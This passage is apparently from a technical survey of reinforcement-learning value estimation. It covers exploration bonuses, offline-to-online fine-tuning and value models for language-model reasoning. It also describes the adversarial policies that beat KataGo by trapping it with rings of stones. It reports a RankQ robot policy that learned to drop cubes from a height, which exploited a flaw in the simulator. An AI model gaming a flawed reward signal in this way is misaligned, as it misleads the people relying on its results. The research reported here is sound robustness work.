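In a maze with a single reward at the goal, OPIQ found the goal, but the other methods, including RND and a DQN agent with pseudo-count bonuses, did not. RND probably failed because the screens looked too much alike. Raising the final bias had little effect in the maze, although it helped considerably in a simpler task. Most of OPIQ's advantage came from optimism when choosing actions. A version with this optimism but ordinary targets still found the goal, and it failed when the optimism was removed.

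### How a bonus differs from a spurious estimate

An exploration bonus and an extrapolation error can lead an agent to the same untried state or action. If a robot has never used full force, either could make a full-force command look like the best choice. Both can lead to useful exploration while the agent is still learning.

Unlike an extrapolated value, a count bonus depends on how often the agent has tried the action. Two untried actions get the same bonus, whereas a network might extrapolate to 500 for one and −200 for the other. The bonus also shrinks with every visit, whatever the outcome. It is useful only while the agent is still learning, because exploring gives up reward available elsewhere in exchange for information. An agent that can no longer learn gives up that reward and gains nothing.

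Learned novelty signals meet these conditions less reliably than counts, because they are also outputs of neural networks. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that RND depends on a suitable initialization of the random network and that its bonus fades as the predictor generalizes. A state can then lose its bonus before the agent reaches it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which allows a statistical analysis of how the bonus declines.

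### Noise that never becomes familiar

Some bonuses reward the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next. An agent watching television static would keep earning such a bonus, because static stays unpredictable however much the agent trains. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this thought experiment by adding a television to a nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning to reach the goal, though some agents still managed it after long training.

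The same thing happened by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent with the next-screen bonus moved back and forth between the two rooms, which helps explain its score of 400. RND avoids this source of error because its target depends only on the current screen.

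According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy for the noisy TV problem was to reward a decrease in prediction error instead of the error itself. Another remedy uses only the features of the screen that the agent can influence, but this fails if the agent holds the TV's remote control. Counting state visits works in small grid worlds, which have few enough states.

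Exploring novel states can waste time even when there is something to learn from them. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime learning facts irrelevant to reward. For example, an agent that already knows a region brings large losses should avoid it rather than study it in detail.

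### Danger that cannot be undone

An optimistic agent learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. In a video game it loses one life, but a real robot that steps off a ledge to collect a bonus may not get another attempt, in which case lowering the bonus after the first visit does not help.

The theoretical guarantees do not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz regard their results as interesting mainly for tasks in which every state is reachable from every other. Strehl and Littman describe an extreme example where the first action leads permanently to either a region with large rewards or one with small rewards. Their guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent stuck in the poor region counts as near-optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

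Burda and colleagues designed their curiosity experiments so that bonuses continued after the agent lost a life. Death was then just another transition, which the agent avoided only because it led back to the familiar start of the game. RND agents, which do receive the game's rewards, often sought out danger once they had collected all the rewards they knew how to get, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

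### Bonuses left in the values after training

If a single network learns the value of rewards and bonuses together, its final estimates include whatever bonuses remain when training stops. Suppose two endless paths bring no reward, and β = 0.05. If each step of the first path has been visited 100 times, the bonus is 0.005 per step, which adds up to 0.5 at γ = 0.99. If each step of the second has been visited once, the total is 5. An agent whose weights are frozen at that point would keep taking the second path, because further visits no longer lower that path's estimated value.

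Learning the value of the game's rewards separately from the value of the bonuses makes it possible to discard the bonus. RND uses a separate output for each and adds them together during training. *When should agents explore?* (2021) does the same for Q-values. Discarding the bonus works best for an agent that chooses its actions from the Q-values. A separate policy trained on the sum has already learned to seek novelty, so dropping one of the value outputs will not change its behavior.

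OPIQ has a similar limitation. A designer can remove the added term C/(N + 1)ᴹ after training, but earlier targets contained both that term and a count bonus, so the learned Q still includes some of each.

### Exploration in training language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, typically by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model must produce a correct chain of reasoning by chance before it can learn from the reward. Exploration in the commonly used algorithms comes mainly from randomness in choosing each next word, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). That randomness tends to disappear early in training as the model becomes more certain of its choices.

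*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that models need a deliberate incentive to find new behavior, but that it is unclear which deep reinforcement learning techniques will scale. The main difficulty is measuring novelty among the vast number of possible texts.

*CDE* (2025) gives a bonus to responses that the model itself finds surprising. Simply adding this bonus to the reward can make training unstable, so the method limits it:

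total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the original reward, B is the bonus, α rescales it, κ sets the cap, and ω usually declines during training. If a correct answer earns 1 and κ = 2, the bonus can add at most 0.5ω. If a wrong answer earns 0, its cap is also 0, so it gets no bonus however surprising it is. This keeps novelty from outweighing correctness, but an original approach earns no bonus until it succeeds.

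*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The paper reports substantial improvements, even when the model gets many attempts at each problem. The entropy term shrinks as the model grows more confident, much as a count bonus shrinks with visits. But a model can become confident without much experience, and if it is confidently wrong, the term would give it little encouragement to explore.

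Other methods avoid a separate bonus. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores whole sets of responses, so the model learns to produce sets that are accurate and use varied reasoning strategies. On a range of reasoning benchmarks, this increased the variety of responses and the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts was correct. That measure favors variety, so the gain does not by itself show that a single attempt became more reliable. *LAD* (2026) notes that many optimistic methods for language models need additional models or uncertainty estimates that take a lot of computation. It instead trains the model to match a distribution over responses, which keeps several good ones probable.

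*CDE* and *Reasoning with Exploration* give bonuses only to responses that the model has produced. These bonuses therefore share the weakness that Rashid and colleagues found in reward bonuses. They do not directly make an untried line of reasoning more attractive, and rely on the network to generalize from the ones it has tried.

### Subtracting the novelty signal

A signal that attracts an agent to unfamiliar actions can also be used to discourage it from taking them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) apply this idea, which they call anti-exploration, to offline learning.

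Subtracting the bonus from the reward would achieve almost nothing, because the training data contain only recorded actions, whose novelty is close to zero. The subtraction has to apply to the next action in the target:

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

where b is the novelty signal. In the table example, the missing action in s₂ had a value of 5 and the recorded one a value of 1. Subtracting b from the reward leaves the target for s₁ at 4.5. If b is 6 for the missing action and 0 for the recorded one, the new formula compares −1 with 1 and gives the correct target of 0.9.

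Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND could barely distinguish recorded actions from others on robot data. They instead used a variational autoencoder's error in reconstructing an action, and combined it with TD3. On D4RL, this method averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks and 42.6 on simulated-hand tasks, while CQL averaged 52.3 and 40.3.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test and got the opposite result, with RND recognizing unfamiliar actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. They noticed that the earlier code used a predictor with two fewer layers than the target network, which may explain the difference, though they could not confirm that the published results used those settings.

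RND still worked poorly as a penalty, because the actor could not find the actions that RND left unpenalized. When the random network took the concatenated state and action as input, the penalty's gradient was noisy and pointed toward recorded actions only when the actor was already close to them. Nikulin and colleagues changed the network so that the state rescales and shifts the features computed from the action. In a small example, the gradient then led smoothly to the recorded action from anywhere in the allowed range.

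| Method | 18 MuJoCo datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| Best ensemble method in the comparison | 85.7 | 83.6 |
| SAC with the RND penalty | 85.2 | 76.6 |

The penalty performed nearly as well as the best ensembles while using only SAC's usual two critics. Both RND networks stay frozen after initial training on the dataset, so the penalty does not fade as an exploration bonus would.

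## Correcting inflated values through new experience: from offline training to online fine-tuning

An agent that is still collecting data can test its own value estimates. If it overrates an action, it chooses that action, gets less reward than it predicted, and lowers the estimate. It repeats this until another action has the highest estimate, then switches to that action. The passive agents in the tandem experiments could not correct themselves this way, because another agent chose the actions.

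### The loop in a small example

In the earlier table example, the only action in s₁ leads to s₂. In s₂, the recorded action gives a reward of 1, while the action missing from the data gives a reward of 0 but has an estimated value of 5. Offline training never removed this error. The table below shows what happens when the agent acts, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

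| After episode | Estimate for the missing action in s₂ | Estimate for the action in s₁ | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4.5 | |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1 |

The correction takes three episodes without reward. The missing action's estimate then stays at 0.63, although its true value is 0, because the agent no longer takes that action. The estimate for s₁ doesn't change in the first episode, because its target still contains the 5. It can fall only after the estimate in s₂ has fallen.

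This correction happens only if the agent reaches s₂ and receives the true reward there. If a faulty sensor reported success, the estimate would stay high. The agent also has to survive, because a robot that breaks in the first episode can't learn from later ones. Finally, its weights must still be changing, because an agent with frozen weights would take the worthless action in every episode.

An estimate that is too low does not get corrected this way, because without exploration the agent never takes the action. This difference matters for agents that have learned to undervalue actions through pessimistic training.

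### When online learning does not correct the values

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020, *DisCor*) call this process corrective feedback and show that bootstrapping can disrupt it even when an agent collects its own data. If each episode ends after one action and its reward, the agent trains on true outcomes, so trying an overrated action reduces the error. With bootstrapping, the training target includes an estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is wrong, more visits to the first state only fit its value more closely to a wrong target.

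Their example is a branching tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right twice to reach one of four leaves, where it receives a reward and the episode ends. Every episode passes through the root but reaches only one leaf, so the leaf values get the least training, even though all the other values depend on them. The network also treats some states as alike, so an update at one state can spoil a correct value at another. The values never converge when trained this way, but they converge in a few rounds if training starts with the leaves and works upward.

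Kumar and colleagues also prove that the delay can grow exponentially. In a family of tasks with 2ᴴ states, training on the agent's own data takes at least on the order of γ⁻ᴴ rounds, even with every transition available and features that can represent the correct values almost perfectly. For H = 20, γ⁻ᴴ is about a million at γ = 0.5 but only 1.2 at γ = 0.99, so the proof does not show that the delay is severe at the discount factors most people use.

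Experiments on small tasks with known correct values give more direct evidence. The learner had access to every transition, so missing data could not explain the errors, and training weighted the transitions by how often the agent's policies would visit them. In one task, the error in the most visited states tended to increase for long periods. When training used the true values as targets, the error in those states decreased until training converged. In other runs, the values settled far from the correct ones, or the error jumped after the policy had come close to optimal.

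The DisCor algorithm gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A separate network estimates Δ(s, a), the error that has accumulated in each Q-value, and each transition gets a weight proportional to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a transition whose target has an estimated error of 3 counts about 5% as much as one whose target has no error.

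Adding these weights to SAC raised the success rate by half when an agent learned ten robot-arm tasks together. After 500,000 steps, the agent had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for ordinary SAC. The benefit was small on standard simulated robots, where SAC already does well. A lack of correction therefore seems to matter most in hard tasks, such as those with rare or noisy rewards.

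### Why performance drops when fine-tuning begins

Offline-to-online fine-tuning is a practical test of whether an agent can correct its inflated values. The agent first trains on a fixed dataset, then continues training with data it collects itself. Performance often drops when fine-tuning begins, sometimes to zero, even though the new experience should improve it.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced the drop in performance of agents pre-trained with CQL to values that were too low, not too high. In a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's Q-values were far below the true returns when fine-tuning began. As they then rose sharply, the agent regained its earlier success rate.

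Suppose the pre-trained agent prefers action A, which is worth 8, but CQL has lowered its value estimate to 1. While exploring, the agent tries action B, which is worth 3. As B's estimate rises toward 3, it may pass A's before new experience has raised A's estimate, and the actor then switches to the worse action. B's estimate looks high only because A's is so low, not because it is inflated, and the agent now has less reason to take A and discover the mistake.

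Cal-QL prevents this by putting a floor under the pessimism. In CQL's penalty, it replaces Q(s, ã), the value of an action that the agent might choose, with

max(Q(s, ã), V_ref(s))

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. If Q(s, ã) is below V_ref(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops lowering it. Cal-QL can usually take V_ref(s) directly from the rewards that followed s in the recorded episode, which avoids bootstrapping.

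If the recorded behavior in the example earned 5 on average, A's estimate should stay at about 5 or higher, so B, at 3, would no longer look better. An action worth 6 could still replace A. The floor therefore keeps the agent from becoming worse than the reference policy, but the agent can still lose some performance.

The agent's shortfall in a state, compared with the best policy, has two parts:

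V\*(s) − V(s) = [V\*(s) − max Q(s, a)] + [max Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Here V\* is the best achievable value and V is the value of the current policy. The first bracket is large when the estimates are too low, and the floor limits it. The second is large when the estimates are too high, and CQL's penalty reduces it.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 simulated tasks, mixing old and new data during fine-tuning. In the table, regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 (no shortfall) to 1 (the worst possible).

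| Method | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without a penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Removing the pessimism once new data arrived left agents worse, on average, than before fine-tuning. Continuing with CQL sometimes lowered performance too, as in the pen-turning task, where its score fell from 55 to 13. Calibration helped most when the dataset was narrow. With varied data, CQL's values were already above the floor, so CQL behaved almost identically with and without calibration.

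The size of Cal-QL's advantage is uncertain. When Choi and Xu ran the published code, they could not reproduce the reported scores for CQL and Cal-QL, and both methods' results varied widely between runs. Some competing methods did much better than reported, including one that reached nearly 100% in a medium-sized maze instead of 2%.

### Skipping the pre-training

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, avoided the transition between offline and online training. Their method, RLPD, starts SAC with random weights and takes half of each training batch from the old dataset and half from new experience.

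Without further changes, this could make the Q-values diverge, even though the agent was collecting new data. Experience can apparently be too slow to limit the inflation, because it provides evidence only about the actions the agent takes.

RLPD therefore adds LayerNorm, which, unlike a penalty, does not discourage the agent from trying new actions. It also uses ten critics and makes many updates for each new step. LayerNorm mattered most when data were scarce. With only 22 human demonstrations across the simulated-hand tasks, RLPD beat earlier methods, but it made no progress on any task when LayerNorm was removed.

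Across 21 tasks, RLPD matched or outperformed the best pre-trained agents after roughly 10,000 new steps. This suggests those agents gained little lasting benefit from pre-training. But RLPD starts with an untrained policy, whose early mistakes may be unacceptable on a physical robot or in a hospital.

### Discarding the old data

RLPD and Cal-QL both keep training on the offline dataset, which takes more computation as datasets grow. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without that data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered, but hardly improved on its pre-trained level.

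They describe a "downward spiral" in the values. The agent's first new transitions lead to states and actions outside the offline data, where pessimistic training has made the value estimates very low. Those estimates enter the targets for the new transitions, and bootstrapping carries them back to earlier states. If the agent continues with CQL or Cal-QL, the penalty pushes the values of untried actions down further. By the time the values recover, the policy may have lost what it learned offline.

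Their remedy, WSRL, begins with 5,000 warm-up steps in which the pre-trained policy acts but doesn't learn. The data from these steps resemble the offline data, so the first targets rely less on the most pessimistic estimates. WSRL then trains with SAC, without any penalty, using ten critics, LayerNorm and four critic updates per step. It usually learned faster than Cal-QL and RLPD, even though both kept the offline data. Filling the buffer with data from random actions instead brought almost no benefit, so the warm-up does more than prevent overfitting to the first few transitions.

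WSRL's performance still dropped after the warm-up, but it recovered faster than CQL's or Cal-QL's. Training only the critic for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps did not prevent the drop, which came when the policy began to change. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method can avoid such drops in every task, because a tiny change in an action can sometimes turn success into failure.

They also fine-tuned a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. Offline training on about 17,000 transitions gave 13 successes in 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of new experience, including 11 minutes of warm-up, the robot succeeded in all 20. A method based on RLPD, which used the same old data but no pre-training, had no successes after 50 minutes, and the robot often got stuck in positions unlike those in the data.

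### Low-reward regions between two good policies

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, propose a geometric explanation for the initial drop. The weights that offline training finds and those that online training eventually reaches may both give good policies, with bad policies in between. Fine-tuning then has to pass through the bad region.

To look for such regions, they averaged the weights of agents from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions and measured the reward of each mixture. In a kitchen task and a door-opening task, the mixtures did worse than the pre-trained agent for every earlier method tested, and reward also dropped when fine-tuning began. In Hopper, reward rose steadily between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights for three of the four methods, and those three had no initial drop.

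This explanation is compatible with the one based on wrong values, since a bad critic could lead the actor into the low-reward region. However, training does not follow a straight line through the weights, so the measurements show a correlation, not the path the agent took. A separate test suggests that missing data alone do not explain the drop, because fine-tuning quickly undid what the agent had learned even when the offline dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy.

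SMAC changes how the critic's estimates vary with the action. For the policy that SAC ultimately aims for,

∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐQ(s, a)/α

where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action and α sets how much SAC rewards randomness. In other words, the directions in which actions become more probable are also those in which their values rise. SMAC trains the critic to have a similar property offline, using the probability of recorded actions in place of the policy's. A diffusion model estimates this gradient, with an emphasis on actions from successful episodes. The values then slope back toward recorded actions, and the critic already resembles one that SAC would produce.

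On six D4RL tasks, fine-tuning with SAC caused a sharp drop in performance for IQL in four and for TD3+BC in five. Cal-QL dropped in three of the four tasks where it could be used. SMAC did not drop in any of the six. Its regret was 34% to 58% lower than that of the best alternative in four tasks, and it ranked second and third in the other two. However, SMAC's offline phase takes about three times as long as IQL's.

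### Ranking actions before and during fine-tuning

Better offline values can matter more than correcting them later. Choi and Xu tested RankQ, which trains the critic to rank actions, on a large pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Each agent learned from 200 offline episodes collected by the model, then from 800 new ones. Initially, the model stacked cubes in 24% of attempts and put a spoon into a bowl in 21%.

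| Method | Cubes, after offline training | Cubes, after fine-tuning | Spoon, after offline training | Spoon, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 9% | 30% | 5% | 21% |
| WSRL | 29% | 26% | 9% | 39% |
| RankQ | 71% | 94% | 48% | 80% |
| RankQ, then SAC | 60% | 33% | 36% | 9% |

With Cal-QL, offline training made the model worse, and fine-tuning did little more than restore its original performance. About two-thirds of RankQ's improvement on cubes came before the agent collected any new data. The ranking also helped during fine-tuning, since switching to ordinary SAC lost most of the gains. The averages cover only three runs, and some methods varied greatly between them.

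The difference was smaller with more simulated training. Choi and Xu transferred the resulting policies to a real robot and tested each on 72 arrangements of cubes. The original model succeeded 31 times, Cal-QL 61 times and RankQ 64 times.

The RankQ policy in that test was taken from 40% of the way through online training. The fully trained version succeeded only 61 times, because it had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height. The cube hardly bounced in the simulator, but it did bounce on the real table. More experience had made the values more accurate for the simulator but less accurate for the real task, so the condition that the agent receives a true reward signal no longer held.

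### How much new experience the correction takes

The table compares how much new experience each experiment used. Each amount is the full training budget, which also covers learning new skills, so correcting the values alone may have taken less.

| Method and task | New experience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL, 11 simulated tasks | 100,000 to 1.25 million steps | Average score rose from 44 to 90 |
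| RLPD, six AntMaze tasks | Up to 300,000 steps | Solved all six, starting from an untrained policy |
| WSRL, real peg insertion | About 8,000 steps | Successes rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 |
| SMAC, six D4RL tasks | 205,000 steps | No initial drop with SAC |
| RankQ, simulated cube stacking | 800 episodes | Success rose from 24% to 94% |

The lower figures come from agents that could already do part of the task. Failures during training do little harm in a simulator, but even a temporary drop in performance can be expensive or dangerous on a machine that people depend on.

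### Values away from the agent's path

Online fine-tuning tests values only in the states the agent visits. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL on a kitchen task with offline data making up 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch. The TD error on new experience stayed small in every case, but the error on the offline data was larger when its share of the batch was smaller. Learning from new experience had made the values fit the offline data less well, and measuring the error only on new experience would have missed this.

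WSRL's warm-up kept the error on old data small in a large AntMaze task, so this damage is not inevitable. But measuring error on the old data and the new experience leaves out states that appear in neither. A higher success rate is also weak evidence about the values of those states if the test episodes never reach them. For example, a robot that learns one route through a maze may keep an inflated value for another corridor if training stops before it goes there.

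## Misjudged positions in superhuman Go: KataGo's value network

An agent keeps the errors in its value network once training stops, however often they make it lose. This happened to KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

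### Learning from finished games

KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves, as Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Its neural network has several outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each possible move a probability of being good, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Training moves the value head's estimates toward the final result of each game. The loss for one position is −log p, where p is the probability the value head gave to the actual result.

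If the value head predicts a 99% chance of winning, the loss is 0.01 when the player wins and 4.6 when the player loses. Confident mistakes therefore raise the loss sharply, but only in positions that occur in the training games. If a kind of position makes up one in a million training positions, a mistake of this size adds less than 0.000005 to the average loss.

The value network's training target is the result of the game, so bootstrapping cannot inflate its values. This makes KataGo a test of how a value network generalizes, much like the Monte Carlo regression in the tandem experiments. The value estimates still affect training indirectly, because KataGo uses them to choose moves, and those moves influence which positions it learns from.

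### Monte Carlo tree search

Before each move, KataGo runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit starts at the current position, follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, and adds that position along with the value head's estimate for it. If the game is over at that point, the search uses the actual result. At each step, it follows the move with the highest

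V + 1.1 · P · √N/(1 + n)

where V is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. At the end, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

The search can correct a wrong value by reaching later positions that the network evaluates more accurately, but this may take many visits. With Wu's settings, an untried move starts with a V about 0.2 below the average for the position. If the policy head gives a crucial move a probability of 0.001, the term with P makes up this difference only after roughly 35,000 visits, so a shorter search would never try the move.

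### An opponent trained against a frozen network

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and used it in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions that searched more.

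The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ends the game if the other player also passes. KataGo, playing without search, lost 247 of 250 games this way. After KataGo's last move, its value head always gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning, although it won only 1.2% of the games. The adversary's value head put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's but of the same general type, so the architecture does not explain KataGo's error. The more likely cause is that KataGo's training games lacked such positions.

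Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the first adversary lost every game. A new adversary, trained against the protected version, learned a different strategy that worked with or without the rule. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

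The adversary itself plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server.

### Rings of stones

In the new strategy, the adversary first sets up a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. In one game, the adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

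KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game. It then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

Much of that confidence was justified, because the adversary gives up so much of the board that KataGo would win with correct play at any point up to its last chance to save the ring. In a sample of 25 losses at ten million visits per move, the capture came about eight moves after that last chance. A high prediction during those moves is wrong. Earlier high predictions were right for a player who would save the ring, but too high for KataGo against this adversary.

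The error also left KataGo with little reason to defend. Suppose one move saves the ring and wins, while every other move loses. If the value head estimates a 99% chance of winning after any of them, the search has little basis for preferring the winning move.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. To test whether the ring shape matters, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the color of one stone. This dramatically changed the evaluation, although it did not affect who was ahead or which move was best. The ring shape therefore triggers the error, but the test does not show that repeated counting is the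 reason.

Unlike the image networks that Kang and colleagues tested, KataGo did not return to an average prediction, which in Go would be roughly a 50% chance of winning. This may be because a ring of stones is unusual only as a whole, and each part of it looks like an ordinary, safe group.

### How far search helped

More search by KataGo lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games at every setting in the table. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

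| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. That much search can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

To see how more search affects KataGo's choices, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier, weaker adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo preferred a correct move in none of the positions at 1,600 visits, in five at 50,000, and in eight at 500,000.

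The fully trained adversary, which had practiced against deeper search, set longer traps. In the games at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

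### Other Go programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People transferred the strategy much more successfully. The Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the strategy against FineArt and Sai, as well as the programs above.

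A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a 2023 post about the attack, suggests that other programs misjudge the same final positions as KataGo but choose differently among the almost equally good-looking moves that lead to them. The adversary had memorized KataGo's usual moves, so another program could disrupt its plan by accident. If so, the adversary's low win rates against other programs show that its preparation transferred poorly, and the value error itself is widespread.

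### Repairs and new attacks

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing a ring, though in a different part of the board.

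Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own continued training on selected positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Some researchers suspected that KataGo had trouble with rings because convolutions process small neighborhoods of the board.

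| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack involves no ring, so value errors are not limited to that shape. However, the attack worked poorly against deeper search.

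Each defense worked against the attacks it was trained on. After KataGo trained on positions from the gift attack, that adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0%. But the program lost again to slightly different rings, which a human would handle the same way. The new attacks took 6% to 26% as much computation as the programs they defeated, except against the transformer.

The transformer result makes convolutions an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may never exploit a mistake. The transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as ordinary training made them stronger.

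The defenses did make attacks harder to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning, which would restore some of the self-correction that a frozen agent lacks.

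These experiments mainly measure wins, which depend on the policy head and the search as well as on the value head. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and they did not test the stronger networks with a larger architecture that KataGo began releasing that month.

### Misjudged positions in ordinary play

The adversary's 97% win rate measures how reliably a specialized opponent can produce a misjudged position, not how often one arises by chance. The adversary needed about a million training games to reach that rate. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Once the strategy was public, however, people could reproduce it, so such positions were rare only while no opponent was looking for them.

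This case also differs from those in which an actor seeks out overrated actions. KataGo too prefers moves with high values, but this did not make rings common in its self-play, possibly because a chance of winning cannot exceed 100%. When KataGo already estimates its chance at 99%, an overrated ring can hardly look better than an ordinary winning move.

KataGo plays some of the stones that complete the ring, but this is not clear evidence that it plays them because of the inflated value. In one of the expert's wins, against KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, closing the ring was KataGo's best move. Its mistake was failing to defend the ring later.

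## Value models that guide language-model reasoning

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps. It chooses its words partly at random, so it can write many solutions to the same problem, some right and some wrong. Developers can train another model to score complete or partial solutions and use the scores to decide which to keep. The scoring model works as a value function, where the partial solution is the state and the next step is the action.

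A value model that guides language-model reasoning usually learns from labels or final results, like KataGo's value head, instead of from its own later estimates, so bootstrapping cannot inflate its scores. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates still favors those whose scores are too high. The value model and the language model normally stay frozen during the search, so the search does not correct a score that led to a wrong answer.

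### How the scores guide a search

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N complete solutions, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the scores while the solutions are still being written:

1. The language model writes K possible first steps.
2. The scoring model rates each one, and the search keeps the b steps with the highest scores.
3. The language model continues each of these in K/b different ways, which again gives K candidates.
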